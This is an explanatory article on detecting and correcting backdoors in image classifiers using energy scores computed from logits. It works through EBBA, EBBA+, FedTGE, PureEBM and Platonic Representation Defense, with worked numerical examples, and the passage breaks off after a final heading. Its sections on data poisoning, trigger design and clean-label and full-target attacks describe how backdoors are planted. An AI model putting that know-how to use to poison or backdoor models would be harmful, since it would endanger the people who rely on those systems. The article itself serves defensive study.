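# Energy-score defences against neural-network backdoors, without clean task data or retraining

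## Backdoored classifiers and what a defender may lack

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose. Researchers have studied this mostly in image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. The label the attacker chose is called the target label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first attack that planted a backdoor through training data. Defences followed quickly, and *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers proposing them.

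Some defences combine the raw scores that a classifier computes just before it outputs a label into a quantity called energy. *Energy-based Backdoor Defense without Task-Specific Samples and Model Retraining* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the main example, a pair of methods called EBBA and EBBA+. They use energy to detect whether a model has a backdoor and which inputs carry a trigger, and to predict the correct labels for those inputs. Much of their appeal is that the defender doesn't need clean data from the model's task or the means to retrain the model.

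### From image to label

A car's camera might use a model to sort photographs of traffic signs into classes such as "stop", "give way" and "speed limit 80". An attacker could make the model classify any sign with a small yellow sticker as "speed limit 80".

The early layers of the network turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, its features. The final layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write the logit for class $i$ as

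$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i^\top f(x) + b_i$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ holds the final layer's weights for that class and $b_i$ is a constant, the bias. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three classes, and a clean photograph of a stop sign gets logits of 5 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit 80" and 1 for "give way". The probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the model outputs "stop".

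### How poisoned samples plant the backdoor

Training adjusts the weights to make the labels in the training set probable. The attacker takes some training photographs of various signs, pastes the sticker onto each, changes the label to "speed limit 80" and puts these poisoned training samples back in the set. The signs' shapes point to other labels, so the sticker is the only useful cue the altered images share. Abad and colleagues found that experimenters most often poison 1% or 5% of the training set.

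Yu and colleagues trace the effect in the final layer. For a triggered image $\hat{x}$ with target label $t$, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to $\mathbf{w}_t$ is $(p_t - 1)f(\hat{x})$. Early in training $p_t$ is far below 1, so the factor in front is negative. Training steps go against the gradient, and each one therefore adds a little of $f(\hat{x})$ to the target's weights. Yu and colleagues then write the triggered features as $f(x) + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the shift that the trigger causes. The target beats another class $j$ by a margin $\Delta$ when

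$$(\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_j)^\top f(x) + (\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_j)^\top \delta + (b_t - b_j) \ge \Delta$$

On the clean stop sign, the logit for "speed limit 80" is 3 lower than the logit for "stop", so the sticker has to add more than 3 to change the prediction. If it raises the "speed limit 80" logit from 2 to 9 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of that label rises to about 98%.

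Gu and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers on a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three broad classes. They used three alternative triggers, each the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The models labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model without a backdoor, so they would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, in which no image carries a trigger. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

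### Variations on the attack

The sticker attack has a single target label, but an attacker can have several. Gu and colleagues also ran an all-to-all attack on handwritten digits, in which one trigger raised every digit's label by one, so a triggered 3 was classified as 4 and a triggered 4 as 5. It worked on more than 99% of triggered images. A full-target attack also makes every class a target label, but gives each class its own trigger, so the attacker can choose the outcome at the moment of use. *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into separate blocks, assigns each class one block in one colour channel, and splits the poisoned samples evenly over the classes. On the sign model, a mark in one corner might produce "speed limit 80" and a mark in another "stop". The paper's motivating example is a face-recognition lock. A backdoor that identifies everyone as one particular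 employee becomes useless when that employee leaves and the company deletes their record, but an attacker with more targets can switch to another employee.

The sticker works on any sign, which makes the attack source-agnostic. In a source-specific attack, the sticker might make the classifier label stop signs as "speed limit 80" but have no effect on give-way signs. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, an account of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describe training such a backdoor by also putting the trigger on images from the other classes and keeping the correct labels on those. The model then has to use both the sticker and the type of sign to choose a label. Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE*, consider such attacks harder to detect because the link between trigger and target label exists for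 only one class of image.

Changed labels can expose an attack, because anyone who looks through the training set may notice stop signs labelled "speed limit 80". In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), an inspection of 300 images found about 20 poisoned ones with wrong labels. A clean-label attack keeps every label correct by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class, here genuine "speed limit 80" signs. Adding only the sticker achieves little, because the model can already recognise these signs from their digits without using the sticker. The attacker therefore also perturbs the image slightly to make the digits harder to use. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but are more realistic, because an attacker may well not control the labels. Extending them to many targets is difficult. When Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in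 *FFCBA*, adapted two strong clean-label attacks to several targets, the triggers worked only 11.13% and 15.3% of the time on average. They then trained a network to generate a distinct noise pattern for each class, which made a clean-label, full-target attack practical.

Triggers also differ in how visible they are. A patch replaces a few pixels of an image $x$, giving $\hat{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m$, where the mask $m$ marks where the patch $p$ goes and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Other attacks blend a faint picture over the whole image, warp it slightly, or alter its frequencies imperceptibly. Some compute a different trigger for every image. Reese and colleagues included models whose trigger was a colour filter, such as a sepia tone over the entire photograph. Such triggers are difficult for any defence that searches for a compact patch.

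### Measuring attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. If 940 of 1,000 stickered signs are classified as "speed limit 80", the rate is 94%. Genuine "speed limit 80" signs should be excluded, since they would count as successes even without a backdoor. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) excludes images of the target class for its multi-source attack. The rate should also be compared with chance. That attack succeeded 30.7% of the time on a 20-class model, well above the 5% that random guessing would give. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly, so a model that gets 970 of 1,000 right has a clean accuracy of 97%.

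A defence can lower the attack success rate without restoring the correct labels. Suppose it cuts the rate from 94% to 3%, but only 600 of the 1,000 stickered signs now get their true label. Accuracy on triggered inputs is then only 60%. For defences that repair the model, Reese and colleagues use a score called fidelity, which is the proportional fall in attack success multiplied by the proportion of clean accuracy that survives. If attack success drops from 94% to 9.4% and clean accuracy from 97% to 92%, fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85.

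Detectors are evaluated with two other measures. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models (or triggered inputs) that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags. A detector that flags 97 of 100 backdoored models and 2 of 100 clean models has rates of 97% and 2%. Even a 2% false positive rate can produce many false alarms. On a sharing platform with 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, this detector would probably catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 200 clean models.

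Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. The TrojAI programme adopted AUROC after its earlier measure, cross-entropy, had led teams to spend their time calibrating probabilities. Even when a detector has a good AUROC, the owner of one suspicious model still needs another way to choose the threshold.

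### Three jobs for a defender

Model detection means deciding whether a trained model contains a backdoor, usually before deployment. Input detection means deciding whether a particular input carries a trigger, which in the car has to happen while the camera is running. Removal means stopping the trigger from having its effect. Weight removal does this by changing the model's parameters, while output correction keeps the parameters unchanged and replaces the label given to a flagged input.

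Reese and colleagues acknowledge that a model detector can always miss a backdoor, and that discarding every model that fails the test may be impractical when models are expensive to build. In their experience, mitigation always reduces clean accuracy, even when the model has no backdoor to remove. It also doesn't guarantee that an existing backdoor will be removed.

### What the defender may lack

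The usual threat model assumes a powerful attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the attacker controls the training data and the model's structure and weights. The defender receives the finished model and does not know the trigger, the target label or whether the model has a backdoor.

Someone who downloads a third-party model from Hugging Face or GitHub, or an organisation that buys one from a vendor, has the weights and can run the model on any image. They rarely have the training set, so they usually cannot search it for signs bearing the trigger sticker. Adapting the model to a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign model on clean Swedish signs, and the new model's accuracy still fell from 74.9% to 61.6% when the trigger was present.

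Many defences that do not need the training set still need a small set of clean task samples, meaning trustworthy examples from the model's own task. This set is often large enough to detect a backdoor but far too small to train a replacement. Abad and colleagues describe a clean held-out set as a standard assumption in the field. The assumption seems mild for road signs, which anyone can photograph, but it is much harder to meet for a medical classifier whose images are private.

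Customers of a hosted model also lack the weights. They send an image to a server and get an answer back. *Lite-BD* (2026) argues that most existing defences are of limited use in this situation. The customer's remaining options depend partly on whether the service returns a score for every class or only the top label.

A defender may also lack computing time. A company that outsourced training to avoid the expense may be unable to retrain the model even if it owns all the data. Detection can also be too slow for a platform that checks thousands of uploads. Yu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse, an early detector that reconstructs a possible trigger for each class, needs more than 8 days for a model with 250 classes, and that BARBIE needs more than 5 hours for one with 200. One recent attack inserts a backdoor into a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds.

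Gao and colleagues' two promises address the missing task samples and the missing computing time. "Without task-specific samples" applies to EBBA, the model detector. The defender still runs images through the model, but they may come from any task. Pictures of dogs or furniture would do for the traffic-sign model. This is a weaker requirement than a clean set of road signs, but a stronger one than BARBIE's, which uses no images. However, BARBIE needs access to the model's internal layers, while EBBA works from the model's output scores. A service that returned only the winning label would not be enough for EBBA.

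EBBA+ requires no retraining. It flags triggered inputs and corrects their labels but leaves the weights unchanged. Gao and colleagues call this backdoor removal, but "output correction" is more accurate because the backdoor is still in the model, and anyone who runs the same weights without the check remains exposed to it.

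## Energy scores computed from a classifier's outputs

Energy scores predate backdoor defences and come from physics, where a system spends more time in low-energy states than in high-energy ones. Boltzmann machines, neural networks from the 1980s, applied this idea by assigning an energy to each state of the whole network. A 2006 tutorial by Yann LeCun and colleagues generalised it into a framework called energy-based learning. An energy-based model assigns a single number to every possible configuration of its variables, and is trained to give low numbers to configurations that resemble the data. These numbers are not probabilities, so they don't have to add up to 1.

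Two later papers, neither about backdoors, applied the framework to ordinary classifiers. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) showed that the logits of any classifier already define an energy. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) used that energy to flag inputs unlike the training data.

### From logits to energies

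Let $f_y(x)$ be the logit that a classifier gives class $y$ on image $x$. The energy of that image and label together is minus the logit:

$$E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$$

The clean stop sign from the earlier example therefore has label energies of −5 for "stop", −2 for "speed limit 80" and −1 for "give way". "Stop" has the lowest energy because the model favours it. A formula from physics, the Gibbs distribution, converts these energies into probabilities:

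$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-E(x,y')/T}}$$

When the temperature $T$ is 1, this is just the softmax function, so the classifier's predictions stay exactly as they were.

The free energy combines all the logits into one score for the image:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)/T}$$

The largest logit usually dominates the sum because exponentials grow so quickly. The stop sign's free energy is −5.07, only slightly below its top label's energy of −5.

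Free energy reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Suppose one image gets logits of (8, 2, 1) and another gets (2, −4, −5), each 6 lower than the first image's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images get the same probabilities of 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.1%. But their free energies are about −8.0 and −2.0.

The temperature controls how much the largest logit dominates the score. As $T$ approaches 0, the free energy approaches minus the largest logit. At a high temperature, all the logits count almost equally, and the score mostly reflects their average. For example, the logits (8, 2, 1) and (4, 4, 3) have the same average. Their free energies are −8.0 and −4.9 at $T = 1$, but −113.58 and −113.53 at $T = 100$. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher ones made familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell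 apart. They recommend $T = 1$, so the defender doesn't need to tune the temperature.

### Why free energy is not the probability that an input is normal

It's tempting to read a low free energy as "this is probably a normal image". Grathwohl and colleagues do connect free energy to how likely an image is:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $p(x)$ is a probability density over images, and $Z$ is the total of $e^{-E(x)}$ over every possible image. Nobody can compute $Z$ for images of realistic size, so only the unnormalised density, $e^{-E(x)}$, is available. This is enough to compare two images, because $Z$ cancels in the ratio of their densities. In the example above, the free energies differ by 6, so the model's implied density is about $e^6$, or 400, times higher for the first image.

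Even this comparison may not mean much, because ordinary training depends only on the softmax probabilities. If every logit for one image rises by 6, the training loss is unchanged but the free energy falls by 6. Training therefore does not require the overall level of the logits to match how common an image is. Grathwohl and colleagues used this freedom to train a classifier called JEM that models the density of the images as well as their labels.

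A model trained to estimate density can still be bad at recognising unfamiliar images. Grathwohl and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the models' densities could distinguish these from photographs of house numbers. Glow, a generative model that computes density exactly, had an AUROC of 0.05 because it almost always gave the house numbers a higher density. JEM's density reached 0.67. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the free energy of an ordinary classifier reached 0.91 on the same pair of datasets. This suggests that when free energy works as a detector, it isn't because it estimates density well.

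### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Liu and colleagues give a different reason to expect familiar images to have low free energy. Each training step lowers the energy of the correct label in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and raises the energy of every other label $j$ in proportion to $p_j$. On the clean stop sign, a step pushes the energy of "stop" down with a strength of 0.064 and pushes the energies of the other two labels up with strengths of 0.047 and 0.017, so the pushes balance exactly. But free energy depends mostly on the top label's energy, so once the model classifies an image correctly, further training on it tends to lower its free energy.

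The detector accepts an input as familiar if $-E(x)$ exceeds a threshold and flags it otherwise. In one example, a classifier gave its top label a probability of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 on a house number. The free energies were −11.19 and −7.11, a much clearer difference.

The improvement was smaller over whole datasets. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six sets of unfamiliar images, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. On average, the detector missed 51.04% of unfamiliar images with the top softmax probability and 33.01% with free energy. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 on average, and fell on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers. With CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the share of missed images fell from 80.41% to 73.60%.

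Computing the score needs no extra data, but choosing the threshold does. Liu and colleagues choose it using familiar inputs, which for a backdoor defender are clean task samples.

A more serious problem is that triggered inputs may not score as unfamiliar. In the earlier example, the sticker raised the "speed limit 80" logit from 2 to 9, which lowered the stop sign's free energy from −5.07 to −9.02. A detector that flags high free energy would rate the stickered sign as more normal than the clean one. A backdoor defence therefore can't simply reuse the rule for unfamiliar inputs.

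### Scores for inputs and scores for labels

Free energy is a score for one input. A defender can also calculate a score for one label by combining its energies over many inputs. Suppose the traffic-sign model classifies a stop sign, a dog and a sofa, with these label energies:

| Image | "stop" | "speed limit 80" | "give way" | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | −5 | −2 | −1 | −5.07 |
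| Dog | −1 | −3 | 0 | −3.17 |
| Sofa | 0 | −4 | −1 | −4.07 |
| Mean label energy | −2 | −3 | −0.67 | |

Each row gives one free energy, which could help with input detection. Averaging each column, the simplest way to combine its energies, gives one mean label energy, which could help with model detection. Here "speed limit 80" has the lowest mean even though none of the pictures shows that sign, so it might be a target label.

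Gao and colleagues' EBBA detects backdoored models by comparing labels. They extend it to individual images with EBBA+, which uses a score they call transferred energy.

Later descriptions of EBBA seem to reverse the sign of the energy. In *FFCBA*, Yin and colleagues write that a label with an "abnormally high energy value" suggests a backdoor, and they describe it in almost the same way in *SFIBA*. Under the standard definition, a label that the model favours has low energy, so a backdoor's target label should have abnormally low energy. The most likely explanation is that these descriptions drop the minus sign, so that large logits mean high energy. Liu and colleagues similarly plot $-E(x)$ so that familiar inputs get higher scores. Under either convention, the suspicious label is the one with unusually large logits.

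### Offsets inherited from training

Comparing labels is simplest if every class starts from the same level. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, argue that raw logits can contain persistent offsets from training. Some classes get larger logits on normal images even when the images contain no stronger evidence for them. Their correction is to average each class's logits over a set of normal images, subtract that average $\mu_y$, and compute the free energy from what is left:

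$$E_{\text{centred}}(x) = -T \log \sum_y e^{(f_y(x) - \mu_y)/T}$$

Suppose the average logits are 3 for "stop" and 1 for each of the other two classes. Subtracting these averages changes the stop sign's logits from (5, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 0) and its free energy from −5.07 to −2.41. Much of the original score came from the classifier's general tendency towards "stop".

Centring the energy did not improve detection on its own. Gursoy and Mansard averaged results over four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On unfamiliar images, AUROC was 0.813 with centred energy and 0.818 with raw energy. On adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a misclassification, it was 0.608 with centred energy and 0.610 with raw energy. Their full detector combines centred energy with measures of how close a prediction is to changing and how stable it is when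 the image is flipped or cropped. It reached an AUROC of 0.658 on adversarial images.

These results concern scores for inputs. Offsets probably matter more when a defender compares labels, because a class with a large offset can look like a target label even in a clean model. Some defenders also can't apply the correction. Gursoy and Mansard estimate the averages from up to 5,000 images from the classifier's own task, and EBBA's defender may have no such images.

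### Training an energy function instead

All the scores so far come from a finished classifier that nobody trained to produce useful energies. The alternative is to train for them directly. Liu and colleagues also fine-tune their classifier with an extra penalty:

$$\max(0,\, E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}}))^2$$

The first term penalises familiar images whose free energy is above a limit $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises unfamiliar images whose free energy is below another limit, $m_{\text{out}}$. When the second term used a large collection of unrelated images, the share of unfamiliar images that the CIFAR-10 detector missed fell from 33.01% to 3.32%.

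Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, found an even larger gap on a more specialised task. He trained a classifier to recognise diseases in photographs of apple leaves, then tested whether it could detect pictures of cars, textures and flowers:

| Score | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Free energy of the finished classifier | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
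| Free energy after fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |

The figures are AUROC. Free energy from the finished classifier was barely better than guessing on cars and worse than guessing on flowers, which tended to get more normal scores than apple leaves did. Fine-tuning on the leaf training set and 1,600 unrelated images reduced accuracy on the leaves from 93.4% to 92.3%. Energies from a finished classifier are much easier to obtain, but good results on a standard benchmark may not carry over to another task.

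Three backdoor defences also train an energy function. One acts before training, one while several parties train a model together, and one after training.

*Energy-based Backdoor Defense Against Federated Graph Learning* (Wan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces **FedTGE**. In federated learning, participants train a shared model without revealing their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated weights to a server, which combines them. Here the data are graphs, such as a network of papers linked by citations, and the model classifies each node. A malicious participant can plant a backdoor whose trigger is a small pattern of nodes and links.

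FedTGE adds a training step in which each participant copies its nodes, changes the copies' features and links, and trains its model to give low energy to the originals and high energy to the copies. Each participant then sends the resulting energies and its model weights to the server. The server clusters the participants by their energies, excludes the cluster with unusually high values, and gives more weight to the remaining participants whose energies are low and similar to those of others. Most of the benefit seems to come from the clustering. On one citation dataset with data split unevenly between participants, the attack success rate was 33.0% with clustering alone and 32.8% with the weighting added.

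The server needs no clean dataset of its own. However, it never sees the participants' graphs, so it can't easily check the energies they send, and an attacker who knew about the defence might be able to falsify them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that FedTGE can't remove a backdoor already in the shared model.

**PureEBM** cleans the training images before anyone trains the classifier. Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureEBM*, train a separate network $G$ that gives each image a single energy and uses no labels. Poisoned images tend to have higher energy under this network than clean ones. The defence then changes every training image in small steps:

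$$x_{\tau+1} = x_\tau - \Delta\tau\, \nabla G(x_\tau) + \sqrt{2\Delta\tau}\,\epsilon_\tau$$

The middle term moves the image towards lower energy, and the last term adds random noise $\epsilon_\tau$. The step size is $\Delta\tau$. About 150 steps removed most of the attacker's changes while keeping the image recognisable. Many more steps would start to erase features that the classifier needs.

Pooladzandi and colleagues tested PureEBM against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned. The main version, whose energy network was trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, reduced the average attack success rate to 1.27%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. The energy network didn't need clean task images. Attack success was 1.39% when it was trained on separate public images and 1.38% when it was trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which every image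 was poisoned. The defender still needs the classifier's training set and has to train the classifier on the cleaned images, so PureEBM can't help someone who has only downloaded a finished model.

**Platonic Representation Defense** can protect a finished model if the defender has other models to compare it with. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply it in *The Platonic Defense* to encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. In a backdoored encoder, a trigger moves an image's numbers close to those of the target class. Independently trained encoders tend to agree on which images are similar, so strong disagreement may indicate a trigger.

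The defender runs each image through the suspect encoder and through trusted reference encoders. An energy function takes all the outputs together and learns to give low energy when they come from the same image and high energy when the suspect encoder's output comes from a different one. At test time, high energy indicates that the input may contain a trigger. A second network, trained on the same kind of data, can replace the suspicious output with one that is consistent with the reference outputs. This leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, much as output correction does for a classifier.

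Chen and colleagues tested the defence against seven attacks on image encoders, using two trusted references. It raised average accuracy on triggered inputs from 0.60% to 66.49%. It was weakest against the Noisy Alignment attack, which still succeeded 18.15% of the time. Chen and colleagues also prove that, if the energy function is ideal, the average energy gap between matching and mismatched outputs is at least as large as the information the encoders share. But the proof assumes that a mismatched output comes from another image picked at random. An attacker chooses the output that a triggered image produces, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover backdoors.

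The references are a bigger weakness. In a further test with four references, Chen and colleagues let the attacker compromise some of them as well. With one compromised, attack success was 0% in three of the four cases and 25.7% in the fourth, where the compromised reference was SigLIP2, a public image-and-text model. With SigLIP2 and one other compromised, attack success ranged from 46.2% to 78.2%. A defender who has trustworthy encoders might also prefer to use one of them instead of the suspect model.

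The attack success rates below are averages for PureEBM and Platonic Representation Defense. For FedTGE they are ranges over five datasets, with 30% of participants malicious and data split evenly among the participants.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedTGE (Wan and colleagues) | Participants that train on their own graphs and report energies; no clean dataset at the server | 79.5–95.7% | 2.1–43.0% |
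| PureEBM (Pooladzandi and colleagues) | The classifier's training set, and images to train the energy network, which may be public or poisoned | 43.95% | 1.27% |
| Platonic Representation Defense (Chen and colleagues) | The suspect encoder's outputs, trusted reference encoders, and clean images without labels | 99.18% | 3.43% |

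## Detecting a backdoored model with images from any task

A traffic-sign model has no correct label for a photograph of a dog or a sofa, but it still ranks its labels. In a clean model, one would expect the ranking to change from picture to picture. Gao and colleagues observed that a backdoored model is especially likely to place the attacker's target label among its top outputs for a wide range of inputs, and EBBA tests for this. The defender doesn't have to know or reconstruct the trigger, because the test looks for a side effect of the backdoor on ordinary inputs.

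### From unrelated images to label energies

The defender collects a varied set of images, which need no labels and can come from any task. The defender runs each image through the suspect model and records the logits for every class, then uses these logits to compute an energy for each label and compares the energies. If one label's energy is far from the others, the model probably has a backdoor and that label is probably the target.

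Gao and colleagues describe their technique as an enhanced use of energy, so their score probably involves more than the plain average in the earlier three-image example. The plain average is enough to show how such a test works, though. Suppose a model recognises five signs, its hidden target label is "speed limit 80", and the defender runs six unrelated pictures through it. The label energies below are invented, and a lower energy means a larger logit:

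| Image | "stop" | "speed limit 80" | "give way" | "no entry" | "roundabout" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −4.6 | −4.0 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| Sofa | −1.2 | −3.8 | −4.4 | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Teapot | −0.8 | −4.3 | −1.5 | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| Beach | −1.5 | −3.9 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −4.6 |
| Violin | −2.1 | −4.5 | −2.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Mushroom | −1.2 | −3.5 | −1.3 | −4.9 | −1.8 |
| Mean label energy | −1.90 | −4.00 | −1.80 | −2.20 | −2.10 |

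"Speed limit 80" is among the model's top two labels for all six pictures. If the rankings were random, this would happen for a particular label about 0.4% of the time. The label comes first only for the teapot and the violin, and each of the other labels comes first once, so a defender who counted only the top label for each picture would see little sign of a backdoor. The mean energy shows the pattern more clearly than the rankings do because it also reflects how large the logits are.

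The plain average would still work if a hosted model returned a probability for every class but no logits. At a temperature of 1, the negative log of a label's probability equals its label energy minus the image's free energy. The free energy is the same for every label on a given image, so using negative log probabilities shifts all the mean energies by the same amount and doesn't change the gaps between them. This would be a problem only if the service rounded small probabilities to zero or left them out.

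### Deciding which label stands out

"Speed limit 80" is obviously the odd one out in this table, but a defender needs a rule for less obvious cases. The usual choice in this field is based on the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To calculate it, the defender finds the median of the label energies, measures how far each label is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index for label $y$ is then

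$$A_y = \frac{|\bar{E}_y - \text{median}(\bar{E})|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where $\bar{E}_y$ is the label's mean energy. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution.

In the example, the median energy is −2.10. The distances from it are 0.20 for "stop", 1.90 for "speed limit 80", 0.30 for "give way", 0.10 for "no entry" and 0 for "roundabout", so the MAD is 0.20. The index for "speed limit 80" is 1.90 / 0.297, or 6.4. The next highest index is 1.0, for "give way". Only unusually low energies count as suspicious, so a label that the model almost never favours shouldn't raise an alarm, however large its index.

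Neural Cleanse applies a median absolute deviation (MAD) test across labels and treats an anomaly index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) also applies this test, but to a different score. EBBA's rule may differ from Neural Cleanse's.

The more familiar approach of counting standard deviations from the mean would fail here. The five energies have a mean of −2.40 and a standard deviation of 0.81, so "speed limit 80" is only 1.97 standard deviations from the mean, because the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation. No value in a set of five can be more than 2 standard deviations from the mean, so a cut-off of 2 would never flag anything. The MAD avoids this problem because a single extreme label barely affects it.

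The MAD also has weaknesses, especially when there are few classes. Suppose a clean model's mean energies are −1.90, −1.95, −2.00, −2.05 and −2.40. The last label is only 0.40 below the median, but the others are so close together that its index is 5.4. The backdoored model's index was only slightly higher, though its gap was almost five times larger. A defender might sensibly require a minimum gap as well as a high index.

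The more classes a clean model has, the more likely it is to trigger a false alarm. If its label energies were independent and normally distributed, each label would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than 2 standard deviations below the middle. The chance of at least one label doing so would be 21% with 10 classes and 90% with 100. Keeping the false-alarm rate to 5% with 100 classes would take a cut-off of about 3.3 standard deviations. Real label energies are neither independent nor exactly normal, so the best way to set the threshold would be to test known clean models of the same kind, but someone who has downloaded a single model and has no task data may not have any.

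### A kernel model of the backdoor

Gao and colleagues support their observation with a theoretical analysis. Later papers from the same research group use a model called kernel regression, in which a classifier's output is a weighted average of its training labels. The training images most similar to the input get the most weight. In *FFCBA*, Yin and colleagues write the output as

$$\psi(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\, v_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}$$

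where $v_i$ is a list with a 1 for the label of training image $x_i$ and a 0 for every other label. They take the similarity function from EBBA:

$$K(x,x_i) = e^{-2\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$$

The squared distance $\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two images' pixels. The positive constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls as the distance grows.

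For example, a training set might contain only three images, one each of "stop", "speed limit 80" and "give way", with $\gamma$ set to 0.5. If a new photograph has squared distances of 0.5, 2 and 3 from them, the weights are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.050. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of 77%, 17% and 6%, so the model outputs "stop".

To add a backdoor, Yin and colleagues, in *SFIBA*, start with $N_b$ clean images spread equally over $M$ classes and add $N_p$ poisoned images $x'_j$ that all have the target label $t$. The model's probability for the target is then

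$$\phi_t(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N_b/M} K(x,x_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{N_p} K(x,x'_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N_b} K(x,x_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{N_p} K(x,x'_j)}$$

The first sum in the numerator covers the clean images of the target class, and the first sum in the denominator covers those of all classes.

This formula explains why a trigger works. A triggered input closely matches the poisoned images in the area of the trigger, so those images get more weight. The fewer poisoned images there are, the more weight each needs for the trigger to work. Suppose there are 10 classes, all clean images have the same weight, and each poisoned image has $r$ times that weight. The target class's probability passes one half when $r$ exceeds 7.2 if 10% of the training set is poisoned, and when $r$ exceeds 79.2 if only 1% is.

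### An input equally unlike everything

The same formula suggests why the target label might appear without a trigger. The following case is an illustration rather than a result from these papers. Imagine an input that is equally far from every training image, as a picture of a sofa might roughly be from a set of traffic signs. Every $K$ is then the same and cancels, and the model's output is simply each label's share of the training set. If a share $p$ of the training set is poisoned, the target's probability is

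$$\phi_t = \frac{1-p}{M} + p$$

and every other label's is $(1-p)/M$. With 10 classes and 10% poisoning, the target gets 0.19 and the others get 0.09 each.

Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so these values also imply a gap in label energy. It is the natural log of the ratio:

| Classes | Poisoned share | Target label | Each other label | Ratio | Energy gap |
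|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.109 | 0.099 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.190 | 0.090 | 2.11 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.0199 | 0.0099 | 2.01 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.109 | 0.009 | 12.1 | 2.49 |

The target's lead in probability is always $p$, but the ratio grows with the number of classes because the poisoned images all add to one small class. A backdoor that uses 1% of the data would be much easier to spot in a 100-class model than in a 10-class one. With 10 classes, the energy gap of 0.10 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, since the four harmless labels in the invented table above already differ by up to 0.40.

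In this calculation, the signal is an excess of training images with the target label. A clean-label attack changes no labels, so the calculation predicts no excess. A clean dataset can also have an excess if its classes differ in size. If one of ten classes has 19% of the images and each of the others has 9%, a clean model would produce the same outputs as the backdoored one in the table's second row.

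### Where a trained network departs from the model

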